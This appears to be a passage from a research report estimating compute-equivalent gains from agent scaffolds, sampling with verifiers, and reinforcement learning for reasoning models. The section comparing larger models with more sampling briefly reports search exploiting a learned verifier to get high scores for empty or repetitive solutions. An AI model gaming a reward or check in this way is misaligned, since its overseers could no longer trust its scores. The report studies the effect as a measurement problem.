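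The specialized scaffold consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate on ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming. On GAIA, it helped some models and hurt others, and two models chosen at random had only a 58% chance of ranking in the same order when the scaffold changed. Gundlach and colleagues also found that Claude models did exceptionally well with Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research results.

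That seems to conflict with METR's finding, but the two studies used different baselines. Gundlach and colleagues measured most effects against one general-purpose scaffold, which makes the model write Python code for every action, and they note that another baseline would have changed the results. They also warn that some specialized scaffolds may fit their benchmarks too closely to work as well elsewhere.

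*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) is a more controlled comparison. It tested five models with three scaffolds on the same 139 questions, three times each. One scaffold was ReAct, another had separate planning, acting and rating roles, and the third wrote a full plan before using any tools. The largest difference was for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where accuracy ranged from 56% with ReAct to 84% with the three roles. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were only 4 percentage points apart on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones.

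The 28-point difference for Opus excludes runs interrupted by a software fault. It shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The difference also reflects both tools and structure, because the ReAct agent had a web browser while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Those two scaffolds improved Opus's odds of success by similar factors, about 3.3 and 3.6, so the tools may account for much of the difference. The clearest effect of structure alone was a drop in accuracy for Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. When it had to write its plan first, it scored 22.6% on the easier questions, well below its score with the three roles and the same tools.

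On the harder questions, Opus was the most sensitive to its scaffold of the three Anthropic models, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on theirs. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a scaffold that made no difference to one model will make no difference to its successor.

### Why cheaper inference is not a compute-equivalent gain

The hundredfold saving isn't directly comparable to the gains in the 2023 survey, most of which are smaller. The survey's compute-equivalent gains express a higher score as an increase in training compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues compare two amounts of inference spending at the same score.

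Suppose a model solves 60% of a benchmark with either of two scaffolds, at $10 per task with the first and $0.10 with the second. The second scaffold is a hundred times cheaper, but the score gain Δ is zero, so its compute-equivalent gain is 10⁰, or 1. By contrast, LATS has a compute-equivalent gain above 10 on the survey's figures, but makes inference 80 times more expensive.

A user could spend the savings on more attempts or longer runs, and any resulting increase in score would be equivalent to some amount of extra training compute. How much the score would rise depends on the task. METR's 2024 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, and quadrupling the budget barely improved Claude Code's results in 2026. In such cases, cheaper inference saves money without making the agent more capable.

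Some of the hundredfold saving could still reflect a real gain in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues compare the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy with each scaffold, which may involve different models. If a good scaffold lets a small model match a large one, that is the kind of evidence the lower-bound method uses. But we can't tell from the prices how much of the saving comes from a smaller model and how much from fewer tokens, and prices include each company's profit margin. To separate these, researchers would need to run several models from one family, with known training compute, under both scaffolds and with the same inference budget. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the four developers on the leaderboard, do not publish their models' training compute.

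## Generating many answers and choosing one

Much of the success of several scaffolds above comes from repeated attempts. Parsel gained more from testing many programs than from splitting problems into functions. A model can also make repeated attempts without an agent scaffold, by answering the same question many times with enough randomness in its choice of tokens for the answers to differ. A selection rule then picks the answer to submit. The survey's compute-equivalent gains for these techniques range from about 6 to above 100.

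### Coverage and selection

Coverage is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, and

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that 100 independent answers are all wrong is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. Coverage, the chance that at least one answer is correct, is therefore about 99.4%. On average, five of the 100 answers are correct.

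Selection is the chance of picking a correct answer from the set. A perfect checker would turn all of the coverage into score. Suppose instead that a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the system submits one of the accepted answers at random. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts on average 4.5 correct ones and 9.5 wrong ones, so the submitted answer is correct only about 32% of the time. More answers don't help, because they add correct and wrong ones in the same proportions. The ceiling is

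p × t / ( p × t + (1 − p) × f )

where t is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts and f is the share of wrong ones. In this example, 20 answers already give 31%. A better verifier that accepts only 1% of wrong answers would raise the ceiling to 83%.

The coverage formula applies to one problem at a time. A model that averages 5% on a benchmark may have a 5% chance on every problem, or it may always solve one problem in 20 and never the others. In the second case, coverage stays at 5% however many answers the model writes. Real benchmarks fall in between. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and found that coverage usually rose smoothly. For Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, coverage on 128 problems from MATH rose from 82.9% with 100 answers to 98.4% with 10,000. Among methods that had to choose an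 answer without the answer key, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

One of those methods was majority voting, which needs no verifier or training. It works if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if most answers are wrong. At p = 0.05, voting can still succeed if the wrong answers are scattered widely. But if the model makes one particular mistake 10% of the time, extra votes only make that mistake more likely to win. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) uses the term "modal ceiling" for voting's inability to fix problems on which the model's most common answer is wrong. Voting also requires answers that match exactly, such as numbers, whereas two correct programs rarely have the same text. Some of the survey's largest gains come from Google's Minerva, which combined voting with fine-tuning on scientific text.

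### A verifier for word problems

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) created the GSM8K problems that many later papers used. They trained GPT-3 models to solve the problems, then trained verifiers to judge the solutions.

1. They fine-tuned a model, the generator, on 7,500 problems with written solutions. They stopped after two passes through the set, because further training made the generator's solutions too alike.
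2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem. A program labeled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone.
3. A separate model learned from these 750,000 solutions to predict the probability that a solution is correct.

For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system submitted the one the verifier scored highest, a method called best-of-n (here, n = 100).

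A 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size together slightly beat a single answer from a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on the same problems. Davidson and colleagues derive a compute-equivalent gain above 26 from this result and estimate that training the verifier took about 0.05% of pretraining compute. They put the inference compute at 200 times that of one answer from the generator, presumably because the generator writes 100 solutions and the verifier reads all 100. That is about seven times the inference compute the 175-billion-parameter model needs for its one answer.

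The comparison is cleaner than most in the survey because the models come from one family, were trained on the same problems, and could all use a calculator. But the bound is large partly because accuracy rises slowly with model size. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that fine-tuning alone would need a model with 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, which implies that a tenfold increase in size adds only about 10 percentage points. The verifier also gave no benefit when the training set was small.

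The 6-billion-parameter system improved as it generated more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then got worse. A larger set is more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly. Cobbe and colleagues got better results by taking a vote among the top-ranked solutions, using the best three to five out of 100 or about 30 out of 3,200. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. They suspect that the verifier often relied on rough cues instead of checking the reasoning.

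### Labels for every step

In outcome supervision, a verifier is trained on final answers. It learns to approve solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and its training data doesn't show where a wrong solution went wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with process supervision, in which the verifier learns from a label for each step.

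People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions that a model based on GPT-4 had written for problems from the MATH benchmark, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. A verifier trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions per problem solved 78.2% of 500 test problems, compared with about 72% when the verifier was trained on final answers.

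The survey's estimate comes from a second experiment, with small models that had used about 200 times less pretraining compute than the large ones. With outcome supervision, the small system scored 52% and the large one 72%, a gap of 20 points. Process supervision raised the small system's score by about 8 points, which gives the compute-equivalent gain of 200^(8/20), or about 8, worked out in the first section.

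This gain is relative to a system that already has a verifier. Process supervision doesn't increase inference compute, since the verifier processes the same solutions either way.

However, to save money, Lightman and colleagues had the large process-supervised verifier, rather than people, label the steps for the small models. The small verifier was therefore learning from a model with 200 times its pretraining compute. They also tested two kinds of outcome supervision, one with labels based on the final answer and the other with labels based on the large verifier's judgment of the whole solution. The large verifier's labels worked noticeably better, and Lightman and colleagues consider them the more relevant baseline. Davidson and colleagues don't specify which baseline their 8 points refer to. A difference of 5 points would reduce the gain to about 4. In the large experiment, where people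 did label the steps, the difference of about 6 points corresponds to a gain of about 5 on the same slope. However, the two large verifiers had learned from quite different sets of solutions.

Process supervision helped at every level of difficulty. On the easiest problems, the outcome-supervised verifier did slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, but the process-supervised verifier did not. Extra solutions helped most on the hardest problems, where correct solutions are rare.

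Lightman and colleagues also tested these methods on 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions per question. The process-supervised verifier got 72.9% right, the outcome-supervised one 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. Voting beat the outcome-supervised verifier in calculus, chemistry and physics, but it scored 32.8% to the verifier's 49.1% on the competition questions, which put it last overall.

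Most later work avoids the cost of human labels. One common method is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step and record how often it reaches the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead takes its step labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and uses them to train a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose.

### AlphaCode

DeepMind's AlphaCode writes programs for coding competitions. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained models with 300 million to 41 billion parameters on public code and fine-tuned them on past competition problems. For each new problem, a model wrote up to a million programs, and the system could submit ten of them.

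It narrowed them down in two stages. First it ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99% of them. Thousands could remain, many of them different ways of writing the same thing, so a second model generated new test inputs and the system grouped programs that produced the same outputs. It then submitted one program from each of the ten largest groups. This clustering resembles majority voting, except that it groups programs by how they behave instead of grouping matching written answers.

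Davidson and colleagues compare a 1-billion-parameter model without six of AlphaCode's enhancements to a 300-million-parameter model with all six. With 1,000 programs generated per problem, the smaller model solved 7.5% of the problems and the larger one 6.7%. Since the larger model took about 6.5 times the training compute, the compute-equivalent gain from the six enhancements is above 6.

Only clustering chooses which programs to submit, although the survey's summary table describes all six enhancements that way. The other five mainly change how the model learns. For example, one trains the model on both failed and successful submissions, labeled as such, and then asks it for a successful one. Li and colleagues report results for the 1-billion-parameter model that separate the effects.

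| Problems solved with ten submissions (%) | 1,000 programs | 1 million programs |
|---|---|---|
| No enhancements | 6.7 | 19.6 |
| Five training enhancements | 12.4 | 24.2 |
| Training enhancements and clustering | 12.2 | 28.4 |

The published gain was measured at 1,000 programs, where clustering made no measurable difference. Clustering became useful at a million programs. Filtering with the example tests matters more, because without it the solve rate hardly rises with extra programs. But every row of the table includes filtering, so the gain of 6 does not include its effect.

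The survey's other estimate is for sampling. With all the enhancements, the 300-million-parameter model with a million programs per problem beat the 9-billion-parameter model with 1,000. The larger model took about 100 times the training compute, so sampling 1,000 times as many programs gives a compute-equivalent gain of more than 100. The gain depends on which two sample counts are compared. Li and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in programs adds a roughly similar number of percentage points to the solve rate, though a little less each time. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the solve rate rose from 16.9% with 1,000 programs to 22.6% with 10,000, 27.1% with 100,000 and 30.1% with a million.

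The small model won using about 33 times as much sampling compute as the larger one, if the compute needed to generate a program is proportional to the model's size. When Li and colleagues held sampling compute equal, the larger models eventually solved more problems, because their solve rates rose faster with each extra program.

Even a test suite is an imperfect verifier. Li and colleagues examined programs that had passed all the tests in several datasets, one program for each of 50 problems. They found that 60% of these programs were wrong in APPS and 30% in HumanEval. In their own dataset they reduced the rate from 62% to 4%, mostly by adding tests. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), research from 2024 showed that such false positives limit what repeated sampling can achieve, and that the best number of attempts is often small.

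### More answers or a larger model

A compute-equivalent gain doesn't include the compute used at inference, so a developer can't use it alone to decide whether to train a larger model or draw more answers from a small one. Several studies have compared these two options directly, but they differ in what they hold equal.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, matched total compute, including pretraining. They compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger on MATH. The larger model answered each question once. The smaller one could spend whatever it had saved in pretraining on extra inference. How far those savings go depends on R, the number of tokens the model will generate in use divided by the number it read in pretraining. A model M times smaller can spend

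M + 3 × (M − 1) / R

times its usual inference compute on each question. The factor of 3 appears because training takes about three times as many operations per token as generating text. With M = 14, this comes to about 258 times the usual compute at R = 0.16, 63 times at R = 0.79, and only 16 times at R = 22.

Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels by how often the small model solved them. They tested two approaches, revising answers and searching with a process-supervised verifier, and used the best settings for each level. The small model generally won on the three easiest levels and sometimes on the fourth, or when R was low. The larger model won on the hardest problems and tended to win when R was high. Where the small model won on the easier levels, the compute-equivalent gain is therefore above 14. On the hardest level, extra inference made almost no difference;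 coverage grows very slowly when p is close to zero.

The comparison somewhat favors the small model, because Snell and colleagues did not include sorting the problems in the compute budget. Sorting required the answer key and 2,048 answers to each problem.

Snell and colleagues also found that search exploited the verifier, producing poor solutions that it scored highly. Beam search, one of their methods, scores partial solutions and continues only the best ones. On easy problems, its accuracy fell as the budget grew. Some of the solutions it found ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long. A verifier trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels was easy to exploit even with plain best-of-n. Snell and colleagues think this is because those labels were for solutions written by GPT-4, which differ from PaLM 2's.

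Brown and colleagues matched only inference compute, and they compared coverage instead of the accuracy of a chosen answer. They split the results by task, not by difficulty. At every budget, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on MATH, GSM8K and MiniF2F, a set of problems that require formal proofs. Of these three, only MiniF2F has an automatic checker. On the other two, a user would already need to know the answer to benefit from the extra coverage. On CodeContests, AlphaCode's benchmark, the larger model almost always had higher coverage.

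Coverage can also make a weak model look better than it is. A 160-million-parameter model's coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% with one answer to 57% with 10,000. Since many MATH answers are short numbers, some of those successes may have been lucky guesses.

In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) report that a model with 1 billion parameters beat Llama 3.1 with 405 billion on 500 MATH problems, and that one with 3 billion also beat it on the 2024 AIME competition. The small models used the best search method for each case, while the large model wrote a single chain of thought for each problem. This comparison doesn't give the two sides equal compute, although Liu and colleagues report that their small models were more efficient at inference. The results cover each test as a whole, so they don't show whether the small models won on the hardest problems.

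The verifiers that Liu and colleagues tested had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, and several were built on models specialized in mathematics. When a 1-billion-parameter generator is paired with a much larger verifier, a compute-equivalent gain that ignores the verifier's pretraining would be far too high.

The choice of verifier mattered a great deal. With some verifiers, search with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did worse than majority voting. One verifier gave high scores to short, wrong solutions. On AIME, coverage rose a lot with more samples, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only moderately. Liu and colleagues found that small models benefited from step-by-step search on harder problems, while best-of-n worked best for 72-billion-parameter models at every difficulty level.

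*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports results less favorable to small models. It measures inference compute roughly, as billions of parameters times the number of answers. On easy and medium problems, one answer from a 32-billion-parameter model was right 65.3% of the time, using 32 units of compute. A 7-billion-parameter model with voting over four answers reached 57.5% using 28 units. It needed 16 answers, or 112 units, to match the larger model. On hard problems, the larger model's accuracy of 50.5% was higher than any the smaller model reached with voting.

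| Study | Compute held equal | Small model won on | Large model won on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Sampling only | Small sampling budgets | Large sampling budgets |
| Snell and colleagues | Pretraining and inference | Easy and medium problems, or light use | The hardest problems, or heavy use |
| Brown and colleagues | Inference only (coverage) | MATH, GSM8K, MiniF2F | CodeContests |
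| Liu and colleagues | None in the headline comparison | MATH and AIME as a whole | No split by difficulty |
| *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* | Inference only (approximate) | None | Easy, medium and hard problems |

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how they choose among the generated answers. The small model does best in studies that use an answer key or a strong verifier, and worst in the geometry comparison, which used only voting.

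### What the verifier contributes

A verifier good enough to pick out the right answer may be good enough to find it alone. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested this on questions about videos. On one benchmark, a strong verifier was slightly more accurate when it answered alone than when it chose among answers from a model with 27 billion parameters, so generating those answers wasted compute. A weaker verifier was much better at selecting than at solving, but its selections were still less accurate than a simple majority vote. Showing that selection works therefore requires comparing it with the verifier answering alone, as well as with voting. Without that comparison, a measured gain may mostly reflect the difference between the two models.

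This problem doesn't arise if the same model generates and verifies the answers. *Blind Spots* (2026) collected 32 attempts at each of a set of computer-terminal tasks from Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, then had the same model score them. On one benchmark, a random attempt succeeded 42.0% of the time and the chosen attempt 54.2%. On a harder one, selection raised the success rate from 21.6% to 35.8%. These gains were only 28% and 41% of what perfect selection would have added, so the 32 attempts must have included a success for about 86% of the tasks in the first benchmark and 56% in the second.

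Many tasks have no reliable checker. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that high coverage isn't enough by itself to identify the right candidate. That takes further information, for instance from running a program, checking a proof or consulting a trained reviewer. A legal argument or a business plan has no test suite, and its possible versions vary too much to choose one by counting identical answers. A learned reward model can still rank them, but the score depends on how closely the reward model matches good judgment, and drawing more candidates gives it more chances to be wrong.

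## Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Developers can also use the checks that pick out correct answers to train a model to write them. The developer gives the model problems with known answers, has it write many chains of thought, and adjusts its weights to make the successful ones more likely. The 2023 survey has no figure for this technique because the first reasoning model trained this way, OpenAI's o1, first appeared as a preview in September 2024. The main estimate since then is a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 on science and mathematics tests. Much of that gain comes from the model writing far longer answers than before.

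### The training loop

RLHF rewards answers that a learned model expects people to like. Mathematics and programming allow a simpler reward, because a program can check the result. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, write the aim of the training as maximizing the expected value of

R(x, y)

where x is a problem, y is a solution that the model writes, and R is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it isn't. One common version of the training repeats five steps.

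1. Sample. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, each with its own chain of thought.
2. Check. A program extracts each final answer and compares it with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs tests instead.
3. Compare. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward. The result is the solution's advantage.
4. Reinforce. The training algorithm changes the weights so that the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and those in solutions with a negative advantage become less likely.
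5. Repeat. The updated model writes new solutions.

Suppose the model gets two of eight attempts right. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time succeeds at least once in about a third of its groups of eight. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, it does so in fewer than 1% of groups. Training therefore needs problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

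The main idea of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an alternative to the PPO algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, is to compare solutions within a group. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, that both algorithms learn from solutions the model has recently generated, not from a stored collection.

In the simplest version, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, not on the chain of thought. A habit such as checking a step or abandoning a failed approach becomes more common only if solutions that contain it succeed more often. The reward also does not depend on length, so a model that does better with longer chains learns to write them.

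### Epoch AI's estimate

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain for Epoch AI in August 2025 by asking how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They assumed that OpenAI had built o1 from GPT-4o. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the total training compute.

The compute-equivalent gain for o1-high, the version of o1 that thinks longest, was about 9 on GPQA Diamond. This estimate comes from an S-shaped curve fitted to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models.

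The shape of the curve matters because reasoning models often score near the maximum on a test. On the usual S-shaped curve, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same number. If that number is 3, going from 50% to 75% takes ten times the compute, and so does going from 75% to 90%. Using a straight line through the first two scores would give only about a fourfold increase for the second improvement.

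Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME competition. They also tried other OpenAI reasoning models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimated compute-equivalent gains mostly fell between 1× and 100×, with a central value of about 10×. They think this is plausibly more than the gain from the transformer on these benchmarks.

They could not extend the method much further. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few models with usable data to fit a curve, and Epoch AI had no compute estimates for Google's Gemini models. The gain from DeepSeek's R1 is especially hard to measure because DeepSeek had partly trained V3, the model R1 came from, on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, so V3 already contained some of the benefit.

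Ho and Berg also warn that the curve doesn't account for progress in pretraining methods. Newer GPT models used better methods as well as more compute, so the curve is steeper than it would be from compute alone. A steeper curve implies that matching o1 takes less extra compute, which makes the estimate too low. The last step of the calculation divides by GPT-4o's training compute, so if GPT-4o already scored above the curve, the surplus is counted as a gain from reasoning, making the estimate too high. Errors in public estimates of training compute add to both problems.

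Reasoning training helped on most of the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks. When Ho and Berg averaged the scores of paired reasoning and ordinary models, they found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks, which is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1. On most of the others, scores rose by more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning models did little better than ordinary models at guessing where a photograph was taken (GeoBench) or at writing short fiction (Lech Mazur's Writing). OpenAI found that o1-preview was hardly better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing.

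The share of real work that doesn't benefit is probably more than one tenth. Benchmark questions tend to have short answers that a program can check, and developers can most easily run this kind of training on such tasks. Ho and Berg make the same point about selection bias but still expect some benefit on a fairly wide range of tasks.

### Better thinking or more of it

Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes it possible to separate the effect of training from the effect of longer thinking, because users can turn its extended thinking on or off. Ho and Berg treated it as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Comparing the older model with Claude 3.7 with thinking off gives the gain from training. Comparing it with Claude 3.7 with thinking on gives the total, and dividing the total by the first figure leaves the gain from longer thinking:

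total gain = gain from training × gain from longer thinking

The two parts were roughly equal. Because they multiply, a total gain of 10 would split into two factors of about 3.2 each.

But Claude 3.7 writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 even with extended thinking off, so the first factor also includes some of the effect of longer thinking. In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies the economics of AI scaling, used Epoch AI's data to correct for this. Ord plotted Claude 3.7's score at different thinking budgets against the logarithm of the tokens it wrote. The points lay close to a straight line, which gives the score Claude 3.7 would get if it wrote only as much as Claude 3.5. The gap between the two models at that length is the effect of training alone.

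| Benchmark | Points from training, at equal length | Points from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord concludes that most of the benefit comes from inference and therefore takes extra compute every time the model answers, whereas the developer runs the reinforcement learning only once. On MATH Level 5, Claude 3.7's chains of thought were up to 30 times as long as Claude 3.5's answers, so each answer took up to 30 times as much compute. More pretraining would also have increased the compute per answer, but by much less. If a developer uses ten times the pretraining compute and increases model size and training text in equal proportion, both the model's size and the compute per token grow about 3.2 times.

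This argument concerns who pays for the compute and when. Ord accepts that it doesn't show reinforcement learning caused only a small part of the improvement, because the training taught the model to make good use of such long chains. The filler-dot experiments with chain-of-thought prompts showed that extra tokens don't help unless the model puts something useful in them, and Claude 3.5 didn't have the same token budget in this comparison. Both parts of the gain matter to a developer deciding whether to train a reasoning model. The length-adjusted figures in the table also matter to a company that expects to answer billions of questions.

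The split on Mock AIME is the least reliable because the older model scored so low that a straight line is a poor fit. Ord expects an S-shaped curve to reduce the imbalance but not reverse it. All three rows come from a single pair of models.

Ord's figures also give a rough check on Epoch AI's estimate. Claude improved by a total of 24 points on GPQA Diamond and 34 on MATH Level 5. Denain found that, across many developers' models, scores rise by 12 and 17 points respectively for each tenfold increase in compute. At those rates, both improvements correspond to a compute-equivalent gain of 100. This is the top of Ho and Berg's range and ten times their central value, so the choice of curve alone can change the estimate by a factor of ten. With length held equal, the same rates give compute-equivalent gains of about 6 on GPQA Diamond and 2 on MATH Level 5.

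### Equal pretraining, unequal ability

Ho and Berg had to guess which base model each reasoning model was built on. Those guesses became easier to check in late 2026. In November, Pachocki released the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, and in December, Kaplan replied with Anthropic's. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed set of unseen data from its own codebase.

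*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, gives values from the companies' charts. The capability index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is an informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
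| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses are comparable only within each company, because companies use different datasets and tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens). OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than its GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning.

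The companies measure the loss before reinforcement learning, so the equal losses suggest that the models in each group started from the same base model or from equally good ones, not that reinforcement learning left their text prediction unchanged. This supports Ho and Berg's assumption about Claude 3.7 Sonnet and makes one of their other uncertainties less important. They could not tell whether OpenAI had built o3 from GPT-4o or from the newer GPT-4.1, but whichever base it used was hardly better than GPT-4o's at predicting text.

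The differences in the index include everything that happened after pretraining. Claude 3.6 scored 2.9 points higher than Claude 3.5, and Anthropic had not yet released a reasoning model, so the differences also include other improvements in post-training. The index also doesn't separate better training from longer thinking.

GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o, which means that its pretraining was better, and it scores 10 points higher on the index. But o1 and o3 score higher still. By the lower-bound method, if GPT-4.5's lower loss came from more compute, the compute-equivalent gain from turning GPT-4o into o1 was greater than the ratio of GPT-4.5's pretraining compute to GPT-4o's. OpenAI has published neither compute figure, and the index has arbitrary units, so there is no sound way to convert the 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1 into a compute-equivalent gain.

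Gains on the index can be roughly converted into years of progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its version of the index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. At the slower rate, which includes the effects of both growing compute and better methods, an improvement of 15.5 points would have taken about two and a half years.

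Epoch AI concludes in a September 2025 newsletter that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's loss chart as showing that, apart from GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the chart, including that OpenAI's set of unseen data is small and that a change of tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could distort comparisons.

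A comment on the LessWrong page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that each company's progress speeds up when it adopts reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale. OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. The timing is suggestive, but Anthropic's pretraining was improving too. According to 机器之心, its models' loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

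The newest models are poor evidence for the gain from reinforcement learning alone, because pretraining has improved while post-training has continued to change. Cotra and Denain calculate that pretraining loss at OpenAI has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. The clean comparisons come from 2024 and early 2025, when companies released several models with nearly the same pretraining loss.

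The figures matter for proposals to limit AI development. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A limit on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Lorica notes Anthropic's further objection that such a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

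### New ability or better selection

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning ability or teaches it to use ability it already has from pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared the share of problems that trained models and their base models solved at least once in a given number of attempts. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both were given many.

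For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Its average accuracy with one attempt has risen from 26% to 47.5%. But given 200 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

*Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025) compared GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with supervised fine-tuning. It found that fine-tuning changed the weights more, and links those larger changes to worse results on knowledge tests. It presents these results as preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies existing abilities, while fine-tuning replaces old skills with new ones.

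It is hard to know what a published model could do before reinforcement learning, because nobody has a full account of its pretraining data. Krishnamurthy and colleagues got around this by inventing a type of arithmetic. The numbers from 0 to 10 have scrambled names that change with every problem, and sums wrap around after 10. In an evaluation problem, the model applies a series of operations to a given number. In an inversion problem, it is given the result and must find the starting number.

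Either kind of problem can be solved forward or backward. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which suits evaluation, and backward reasoning undoes them from the end, which suits inversion. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems with two to five steps. They trained one copy on only forward solutions, one on only backward solutions, and one on a random mixture. All three then solved about 80% of such problems. The researchers then gave each copy the same reinforcement learning on harder problems, with six to nine steps.

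| Solutions in the fine-tuning data | Accuracy before, 2–5 steps | Accuracy after reinforcement learning, 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Both | about 80% | at least 95% |

The copy that had seen both methods learned to choose the method that suited each problem, and that choice explains most of its improvement. The other two copies, which had each seen only one method, improved only on problems that suited that method, and neither discovered the other one.

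Some of the improvement came from carrying out a method more reliably, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call strategy improvement. For example, backward reasoning on inversion problems got much better. This happened only if reinforcement learning used harder problems than fine-tuning had.

The experiment also suggests why some reasoning habits seem to appear suddenly during training. When the researchers made 90% of the problems evaluation problems, the share of forward solutions rose to match. The model was choosing the right method for more of the problems it received, though someone who saw only its output might have thought it had started to prefer forward reasoning.

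This is strong evidence about a small model trained on about a thousand problems for at most 1,000 steps. Companies train far larger models for far longer, which might produce methods that never appeared in this experiment.

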